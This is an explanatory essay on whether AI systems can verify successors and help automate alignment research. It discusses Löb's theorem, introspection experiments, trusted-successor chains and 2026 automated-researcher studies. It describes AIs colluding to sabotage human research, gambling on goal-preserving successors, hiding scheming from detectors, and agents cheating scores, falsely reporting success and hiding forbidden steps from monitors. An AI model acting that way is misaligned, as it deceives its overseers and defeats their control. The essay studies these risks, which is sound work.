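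An AI might also build a successor without being sure that it would keep the AI's goals. Suppose developers are about to replace an AI, and it can expect to achieve 10% of what it wants if it does nothing. A more powerful successor would achieve 90% if it kept the AI's goals and nothing if it didn't. If *p* is the chance that it keeps them, the successor would achieve 0.9*p* of what the AI wants on average, so the AI should build it whenever *p* is above about 11%. If the AI could expect to achieve 60% by doing nothing, *p* would have to be above about 67%.

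An AI in a weak position would therefore have the most reason to gamble. Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running a model once they have a better one, which puts most models in a weak position. But Salib uses this point to argue that existing AI systems would want to slow progress down.

Several AI systems might try to do that together, in case one of them stopped cooperating. Salib suggests that they could reach an agreement by showing each other their code, and that there might be very few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware, to stop people from building the superintelligence that would destroy them.

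This proposal is partly self-defeating. Salib acknowledges that reading another AI's code may be a hard interpretability problem, and interpretability is also one of the main obstacles to aligning a successor. AI systems that could read each other well enough to enforce a halt would therefore have less need for a halt, and they could even build a joint successor. People would also have little reason to be reassured by AI systems that secretly sabotaged their work, since developers would rightly regard such systems as misaligned.

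The simplest objection is that developers can improve an AI regardless of what it wants. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI can do every cognitive task about as well as an average person, "at least if AIs have their way". As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, and Anthropic has said that its recent models can accelerate their own development. But people still direct much of this work, and they, not the AIs, decide when to train the next model.

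AI capabilities have shown no sign of a plateau. In 2026, Anthropic's models became much better at hacking, and OpenAI's models became much better at doing mathematics without written reasoning. This doesn't refute the prediction, because today's models are still uneven and may have no lasting goals to protect. But it shows that capabilities can keep rising while models help to build their replacements, without any of them deciding that the risk to its own goals is acceptable. Developers have not left that choice to the models, so it would have been a mistake to rely on them to hold back.

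### Why a logical system cannot vouch for an equal

The strictest way for a model to verify its successor would be to prove that the successor is safe. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether an AI could do this and found that Löb's theorem was an obstacle.

Suppose an AI runs a power grid and takes an action only when it can prove that the action is safe. It must decide whether to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of logic. The AI can prove that the successor will take an action only when the system contains a proof that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the AI must also prove that whatever the system proves safe really is safe.

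Let Z be the statement "cutting the hospital's power is safe", and let □Z again mean "there is a proof of Z". The AI needs its system to prove "□Z implies Z", and to prove the same for every other action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, the system could then prove Z itself. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Statements in logic can refer to themselves, so we can write a sentence L that means "if there is a proof of L, then Z is true".
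2. Suppose there is a proof of L. The system can then prove what L says, and by checking the proof it can also prove that L has one. Together these give a proof of Z. So □L implies □Z.
3. The system has proved that □Z implies Z. So □L implies Z.
4. But "□L implies Z" is exactly what L says, so the system has now proved L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and by step 3, Z is true.

The system has concluded that cutting the hospital's power is safe without considering any facts about hospitals. It could reach the same conclusion about any other action, so an AI that trusted all its own proofs would approve everything. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". The AI on the power grid could check each of the successor's actions for itself, but then it would gain little from having a faster successor.

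A stronger formal system can verify a weaker one. In a series of ever stronger systems, an AI using the third could approve a successor using the second, which could approve one using the first. But each successor could prove less than the one before, and eventually one would be unable to approve another.

### Partial solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle. In one, each AI trusts its successor's proofs as long as an unknown number *k* is above zero, and the successor works with *k* − 1. No AI in the line learns what *k* is, but it can be as large as the designers like, so the line can be as long as they need. It is unclear how a real AI would interpret *k*. Another construction lets a system trust an equally strong successor, but the system must also believe that standard mathematics contains a contradiction.

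*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that handing over control is especially hard because letting another agent act requires trusting every judgement it might ever make, rather than a single judgement one has chosen to accept. One remedy is to let the second agent prove things but not act on them. Similarly, an AI that modifies itself could leave some parts of its code off limits.

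Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and presents two that avoid the problem. Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid it too. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would prefer not to modify the other when given the chance. The second agent can be the first one at a later time.

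Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. This is less useful than it sounds, because such an agent has already decided everything it will ever do and leaves no decisions to its later self. A second result covers agents that make decisions one at a time. It assumes that these agents don't undermine themselves, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They present the results as sketches for others to develop.

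*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves more broadly that no procedure can certify every possible improvement to an AI. The result is related to Rice's theorem, under which no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. But an AI can limit itself to changes it can check, just as programmers prove things about particular programs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that an AI could still trust a successor approximately and for a limited time.

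Approximate trust may not last through many rounds of improvement. If each successor has a 95% chance of keeping the original goals, the chance that the goals survive 20 rounds is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a 99.9% chance each time, it is about 98%. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that an AI may change the process it uses to choose improvements, in which case people would have to recheck any earlier guarantee. The survey treats it as an open question how well goals would last through a long series of updates.

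The obstacle therefore offers people little protection, because it stops only an AI that insists on proof. An AI about to lose everything might settle for an 11% chance, and people also build new AI systems without proof.

A complete solution would help people less than the shared-technology argument suggests. Demski and colleagues distinguish an AI's trust in another AI, which helps preserve any good properties the first AI has, from people's trust in an AI, which also requires them to work out which properties they want. A published theorem would be available to everyone. People who already had an aligned AI could use it to keep later versions aligned, but a misaligned AI could use it just as effectively to preserve its own bad goals.

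### Whether models can report their own internal states

An AI that wants to pass on its goals has to know what they are. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* argues that today's models lack a "faithful functional self-model", meaning an accurate internal picture of how they process information, make mistakes and respond to changes in themselves. Researchers have begun to test how much models know about their own internal states.

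A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, because it has learned from so much human writing about thoughts and feelings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by the Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026), describes a way around this problem called *concept injection*. For example, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a comparison text to get a pattern that represented "all caps". Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

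Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. The two best models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the right place and strength.

Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and does not come from the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it. The experiments support the first three conditions but give only indirect evidence for the fourth.

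Later experiments found similar abilities in models whose weights are public. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma3-27B. The model's detection rate means little without its rate of false alarms, meaning how often it reported an injection when there was none:

| Version of Gemma3-27B | Detected an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% |
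| As released | 10.8% | 0% |
| With its tendency to refuse suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version reported injections about as often when there were none, so its reports were no better than guesses. The released version gave no false alarms but missed most injections. The researchers suspected that training had taught it to deny having thoughts, so they suppressed the internal pattern linked to refusing requests, and detection rose almost sixfold. In another test, a small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, without increasing false alarms.

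Models detect an injected concept more easily than they identify it. With refusals suppressed, Gemma detected the injection and named the concept in only 24.1% of trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that two other models also often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently apples. The two models gave no false alarms in 80 control trials. A model that notices something unusual but cannot identify it could not describe its own goals to a successor.

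These abilities may grow. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that information about an injection appeared in a model's middle layers and then faded before the model answered, so the 20% rate may understate what models can detect. But in all of these experiments, someone had just inserted the concept. A model might not notice anything unusual about a goal that has been spread through its whole network since training.

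### Why a true report may not help people

A future model that knew its own goals perfectly could use this knowledge to check a successor, but people would have only the model's report of what those goals were. Researchers can score a model's answers in the injection experiments because they chose the injected concept themselves. They have no known answer to compare with when they ask a model about its real goals.

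Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their model has a hidden harmful aim. A model without such an aim always denies having one, and a model with one denies it 95% of the time. If the model denies having a hidden aim, the chance that it has one falls only from 20% to about 19%. If models with hidden aims admitted them half the time, a denial would lower the chance to about 11%. Better self-knowledge does not by itself make a model more likely to confess. Even if this model's denial is true, the developers can't tell it from a false one.

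An honest model could also be wrong about itself. In another of Lindsey's experiments, researchers made a model's answer begin with an out-of-place word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when the researchers had first injected the concept of bread into the internal states the model consulted, it accepted the word as intentional.

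People can sometimes learn more by reading a model's internal states than by asking it. *Latent Introspection* found signs of an injection inside models that did not report it, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how one group of internal features responds to an injection and turns off another group that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Researchers who understood such a mechanism well could watch it directly instead of relying on the model's answer. This gives some support to the shared-technology argument, because whatever a model uses to examine itself must be somewhere in the network, which the developer can access.

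But the developer still has to find the mechanism and work out what it means, which the model may never need to do. The model might also learn to control what the developer sees. Lindsey asked models to write out an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while trying not to. The concept of aquariums was stronger in the models' internal activity when they were told to think about it, and offering a reward for doing so had a similar effect. The concept was still detectable when they tried to suppress it, so their control was far from complete.

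## Whether an AI able to solve alignment can be used to solve it

The most general form of the shared-technology argument is that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to do alignment research, so people could have it do that research. This form does not depend on any particular tool, such as a code reader or detector. Here T is research ability, and S is a solution to alignment that people can recognise and use.

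A commenter on an online forum put the argument as a dialogue. Bob worries that people will not have time to solve alignment, because AI systems will take over AI research and make progress very fast. Alice replies that the same systems could speed up alignment research, so people may end up no worse off. Alignment might even gain more, because a shortage of computing power could hold back capabilities research before it held back alignment research.

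Whether Alice is right depends on how much each kind of research speeds up. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is 10 years away and alignment would take 20. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, dangerous AI arrives in one year and the alignment solution in two, which is too late. If alignment research instead becomes 25 times faster, the solution arrives in about ten months, before dangerous AI. But suppose people spend one of those 20 years reading and judging results, and AI cannot shorten that year. The other 19 years shrink to about nine months, so the solution takes 21 months and arrives after dangerous AI.

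Carlsmith, in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, fears this last case, in which AI speeds up its own development while safety work stays "bottlenecked on slow, scarce humans". Alice's reply therefore works only if people can hand over most alignment research to AI. They can safely hand over only work that they can check or that comes from a system they trust.

### The chain of trusted successors

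Optimists hope to build up trust in stages. In one version of the plan, described in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, developers start with AI agents that can do research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. At that level, developers can still check whether the agents follow instructions. They ask the agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks, and that system builds the next one. No system has to align one much cleverer than itself, and more labour becomes available for checking as the work gets harder.

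An agent limited to 12-month tasks has no obvious way to train one for 24-month tasks. The essay suggests that many copies of the weaker agent could work together to grade one stronger agent. They could also collect hard forecasting questions about past events, hide the answers from the stronger agent and score its forecasts. They could do this without being able to work out the answers themselves, because the outcomes are already known.

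If people can trust each system with tasks twice as long as the previous system's, the chain can be short, because seven doublings lead from one year to more than a century. One commenter supposes that each step has a 98% chance of preserving alignment, so the chance of preserving it through all seven is 0.98⁷, or about 87%. The result then depends most on the first agents. If they have only a 50% chance of being trustworthy, the chance of success falls to about 43%.

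Several commenters object that the first link already assumes a solution to alignment. The essay's author answers that the first system can be quite limited, and only has to follow instructions on research tasks much like those in its training. It does not have to pass what the author calls the "god emperor test" of whether an AI with absolute power would still leave democratic institutions in charge. To take over, the first system would have to disobey in the middle of a familiar kind of task. The author thinks training is more likely to prevent that than to produce good behaviour in an AI that suddenly commands an army.

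Critics doubt that the task would stay familiar. An agent that can do a year of valuable research can probably reason about almost anything, including why it is doing the work and what it could do with more power. It might then consider options that never came up in training, even if the project looks like ordinary research to its developers.

Participants also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence from existing models. In a 2025 study, OpenAI models sometimes took covert actions against their instructions, and extra training reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it. The essay's author stressed that the behavior was rare. One of the study's researchers agreed that the models were not consistently scheming, but was worried that current methods could not remove even these easy cases.

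Later links could also fail because the problems change. One commenter points out that people learn little about stopping a chatbot from flattering users by stopping it from inventing facts. If more capable systems fail in new ways, a system that was good at solving earlier problems may be poor at solving the new ones.

### Telling good alignment research from bad

Carlsmith accepts that an AI capable of escaping human control could probably do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that it would probably have to solve alignment for itself eventually. He therefore asks why people might still fail to get this research from it. Even if the AI is not plotting against them, they may be unable to tell good research from bad, and then they cannot train the AI to do better or know when to rely on it.

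People can judge research by examining the work itself or how it was produced. For example, they can check the equations in a physics textbook or find out whether competent physicists wrote it. Each approach has weaknesses when the author is an AI.

Human experts can review AI-written alignment research as they would a colleague's, but they already disagree about which human-written work is good. They also usually know that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, whereas an AI might have learned to flatter them or exploit flaws in their grading. Other AI systems can help by debating the work or splitting it into smaller questions, but Carlsmith doubts that this is always enough. For example, a large team of untrained workers could probably not judge a new paper in string theory, even one small piece at a time.

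Researchers can judge the process by studying how an AI behaves on tasks they can check and using that to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. They can also examine its internal states. An AI secretly pursuing its own aims could distort the behavioural evidence, and perhaps the internal evidence too.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the kind of research. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. Most experimental science needs more judgement, but a wrong interpretation tends to lead to predictions that later experiments contradict. Carlsmith is reasonably hopeful about handing both kinds of work to AI. The greatest concern is conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers to plan for or whether a body of evidence makes a system safe. People can evaluate such work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they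 have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first and using it to find better ways of judging other alignment research. For instance, AIs could run thousands of experiments on how well debate helps people reach correct answers. This would help only if findings from questions with known answers also applied to questions without them.

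### Hiring an expert without being one

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is much less hopeful. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert cannot make the client understand why this is impossible. Wentworth expects that people who hand alignment to an AI will, like the client, not know what to ask for or whether they have received it, however good the AI is.

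In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal states and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their manager concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts its answer. The interpretability tool worked and the model had no hostile aim, but the manager wrongly assumed that the answer had something to do with the plan's likely results. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler, and points out that people cannot fix a failure they do not notice.

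A review published with the essay replies that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing one. If this were false in general, even a person who had solved alignment could not convince anyone else. Another critic notes that companies delegate intellectual work all the time, and that no single person could design a whole aeroplane or phone.

Wentworth answers that such arrangements mostly work when the product is standardised or when other experts can notice bad work. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for a simple app to track customers. He could see that it was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't tell in advance which developers were competent or afford to keep hiring new ones until one succeeded.

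The uncle at least found out, and clients can sometimes judge a result without expertise. A customer who cannot write software can still see that an app is slow, and President Kennedy did not need to understand rocket design to see whether astronauts had returned from the moon. But Louis XV could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine without getting one, because nobody had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. Alignment is closer to the vaccine case, with the added problem that the clearest test of a superintelligence's aims is to give it real power. Wentworth proposes that people learn more about aligning systems cleverer than themselves, since even a partial understanding would make them better clients.

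### Clymer and Yudkowsky on passing the work to AI

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer proposed a way for people to hand over alignment research to AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked for a simple principle by which humans who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could produce an AI whose arguments they have reason to trust. His example was a funding organisation that wrongly believes advanced AI is decades away, and whose judges give prizes to reassuring essays. If it trains an AI on those judgements, the AI will learn to reassure the judges rather than tell them they are wrong.

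Clymer answered with a version of the chain in which developers first train an AI to imitate three months of Yudkowsky's work. That AI would create one that imitates six months of his work, and so on up to many decades. The AI would learn how a careful person changes their mind in response to evidence, rather than to repeat what people believe now. It could therefore reach conclusions its trainers had not, much as they might have with more time.

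Yudkowsky replied that a machine able to imitate him would already be dangerous, because a mind at that level starts to reflect on itself and on what it wants. He compared the plan to having people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to a government of geniuses. Clymer preferred the word "creating" to "controlling" in this comparison, because each system in the chain has to be trustworthy and the people at the start could not restrain the ones at the end.

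Clymer agreed that the first imitations might pretend to be aligned, and called preventing this the main problem left for humans. Another participant asked what developers would do if they caught one pretending, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide its reasoning better. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using a different one to check whether the deception was gone. The participant doubted that developers could tell a model that had stopped deceiving them from one that had learned to evade both methods.

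By the end of the exchange, much of the disagreement was about whether researchers can detect deception in a system at roughly human level. Under Clymer's plan, people don't have to judge the work of a superintelligence, but they still have to judge the first system correctly.

### Why mathematics was easier to hand over

When AI systems solved famous problems in 2026, mathematicians could check the solutions without judging the systems' character. OpenAI's models, for example, proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, was ready the next day.

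Earlier that month OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of what computers can approximate efficiently. That proof also had a Lean version. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. So people can rely on a proof even when experts had not thought of its main idea.

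Mathematicians had written down these conjectures long before an AI proved them, so Lean could check each proof against an exact statement. Alignment researchers have statements that exact for only some parts of their work.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is consistently wrong. Alignment research contains tasks from across this range:

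| Task | What can check the result | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that the software around an AI has some property | A proof-checking program | Whether it is the right property |
| Reduce a known fault, such as flattery | Test scores | How the model behaves outside the tests |
| Find hidden aims in a model | Trial models with planted aims | Whether real hidden aims look similar |
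| Train a model cleverer than its supervisor | Questions with known answers | Whether the method works when nobody knows the answer |
| Decide whether a new model is safe to use | Human judgement | Whether that judgement is right |

The last task is the most important to get right, and it can go wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is secretly scheming. Each of their ten studies would give a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model were safe and 50% if it were scheming. If all ten results are reassuring and independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.07%. But if the studies all depend on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as one study, and the chance is still about 12%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written studies to share assumptions more often than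 human ones, because copies of one model have the same weights and training.

Training may also make mistakes harder to find. If developers reward research that looks right to human reviewers, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers miss. Current models already sometimes present failed work as successful. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. Developers can catch these cases because they know the tasks are impossible. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes, but with a dangerous system people may get only one try.

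This is a serious problem for Alice. Researchers who want a more capable model can usually train one, measure it and try again. If AI speeds up measurable work most, it will tend to speed up capabilities research more than the parts of alignment that depend on judgement. Carlsmith offers some reassurance by noting that companies also want AI to do work that is hard to grade, such as planning a business or finding a cure for cancer, and so will pay for better ways to evaluate it. Those methods might still arrive too late to help with alignment.

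### Experiments with AI researchers

Two experiments at Anthropic tested AI systems on alignment problems where results could be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which resembles the problem of humans supervising a superintelligence. They scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong model. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the properly trained one 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

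Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% of the same gap within five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and so could fit their methods to the test. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

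The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some found correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a task about judging computer programs, some ran the programs instead of finding a way to learn from the weak model. The researchers blocked some of these tricks, and the agents found others, so the score was a good check only while people kept looking for ways to cheat it.

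*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They had to improve several test scores at once without making the model less capable, and the researchers kept another test hidden from them. On all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the score on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

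Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each person up to eight hours. These ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

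The experiment also included a small version of one step in the chain, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. After only about 2,400 training examples, that early version came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. People had chosen the faults and the tests, so Sonnet 5 did not have to decide what a trustworthy successor would be like.

Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, and others hid a forbidden step to get their method past an automated review. The figure excludes any cheating the monitors missed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging", even though researchers can now measure many common failures.

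Agents did much worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents that also ran on Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

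The agents completed all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, so the agents did not fail for lack of criticism. They mostly responded to it by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

The study covers only two papers, neither chosen as a test of alignment research, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Developers have released stronger models since. Still, the same model outperformed experienced researchers when it had a score to improve, and failed when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

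Human reviewers are not a very reliable check either. Kirgis and colleagues report that in 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But in 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. If alignment depended on judgements this uncertain, people could easily accept a bad solution.

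### Clever enough to help but too weak to rebel

Some critics think using AI to solve alignment is hopeless because any AI clever enough to do it would also be able to overpower people. They argue that instructions always contain gaps and conflicts, so an AI has to work out what its aims are. An AI able to solve alignment would be good at this kind of reasoning, and it would spend the equivalent of years thinking about the motives of AI systems. It would very likely notice if its own aims differed from those of its makers, and would then have a reason to stop helping. Even if a suitable level of ability existed, critics expect companies to race past it.

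In the terms of the circularity charge, the critics claim that U, the ability needed for the alignment work, is at least as high as D, the ability at which a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. This treats solving alignment as a single task. The 2026 experiments show that AI can already do some useful alignment work without being able to take over, so U is below D for that work. The critics could still be right about the conceptual work, which is also the hardest for people to check.

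An AI can also be brilliant in one field without being dangerous. The systems that proved the local smoothing conjecture succeeded where human experts had failed for 35 years, but they did not gain control of anything by doing so. Skill at alignment may be more dangerous than skill at mathematics, because alignment can involve computer security, human psychology and strategy, all of which would help an AI to rebel. Carlsmith acknowledges this, but notes that leading models already learn about these subjects from ordinary internet text.

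People can also raise D by giving an AI no way to copy itself out, no control over important systems and little chance to manipulate anyone. The AI must then be more capable before it can cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers using even an AI known to be scheming, provided that people can block its dangerous options, check its work very thoroughly and get it to do its best. He says this should frighten people, and that they should first look for another plan, such as slowing AI development. If they do try it, he says, they should stick to experiments and proofs, and aim to learn enough to build a replacement that isn't scheming.

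Defenders of the plan add that an AI above D is dangerous only if it wants to rebel. They hope that the first AI able to take over the research will be aligned well enough to do it honestly, and they do not expect to depend on a misaligned system that fails to notice its own aims. They think aligning that first AI is much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Critics reply that nobody knows how to give even a weak AI a chosen goal.

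The time available also matters. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes 10,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher working at ten times human speed. If a company kept its AI at that level for six months, it would get 50,000 researcher-years of work. But one discovery often depends on another, so some of the work could not run in parallel, and any one line of research would advance by only about five years. Experiments and human review could slow it further.
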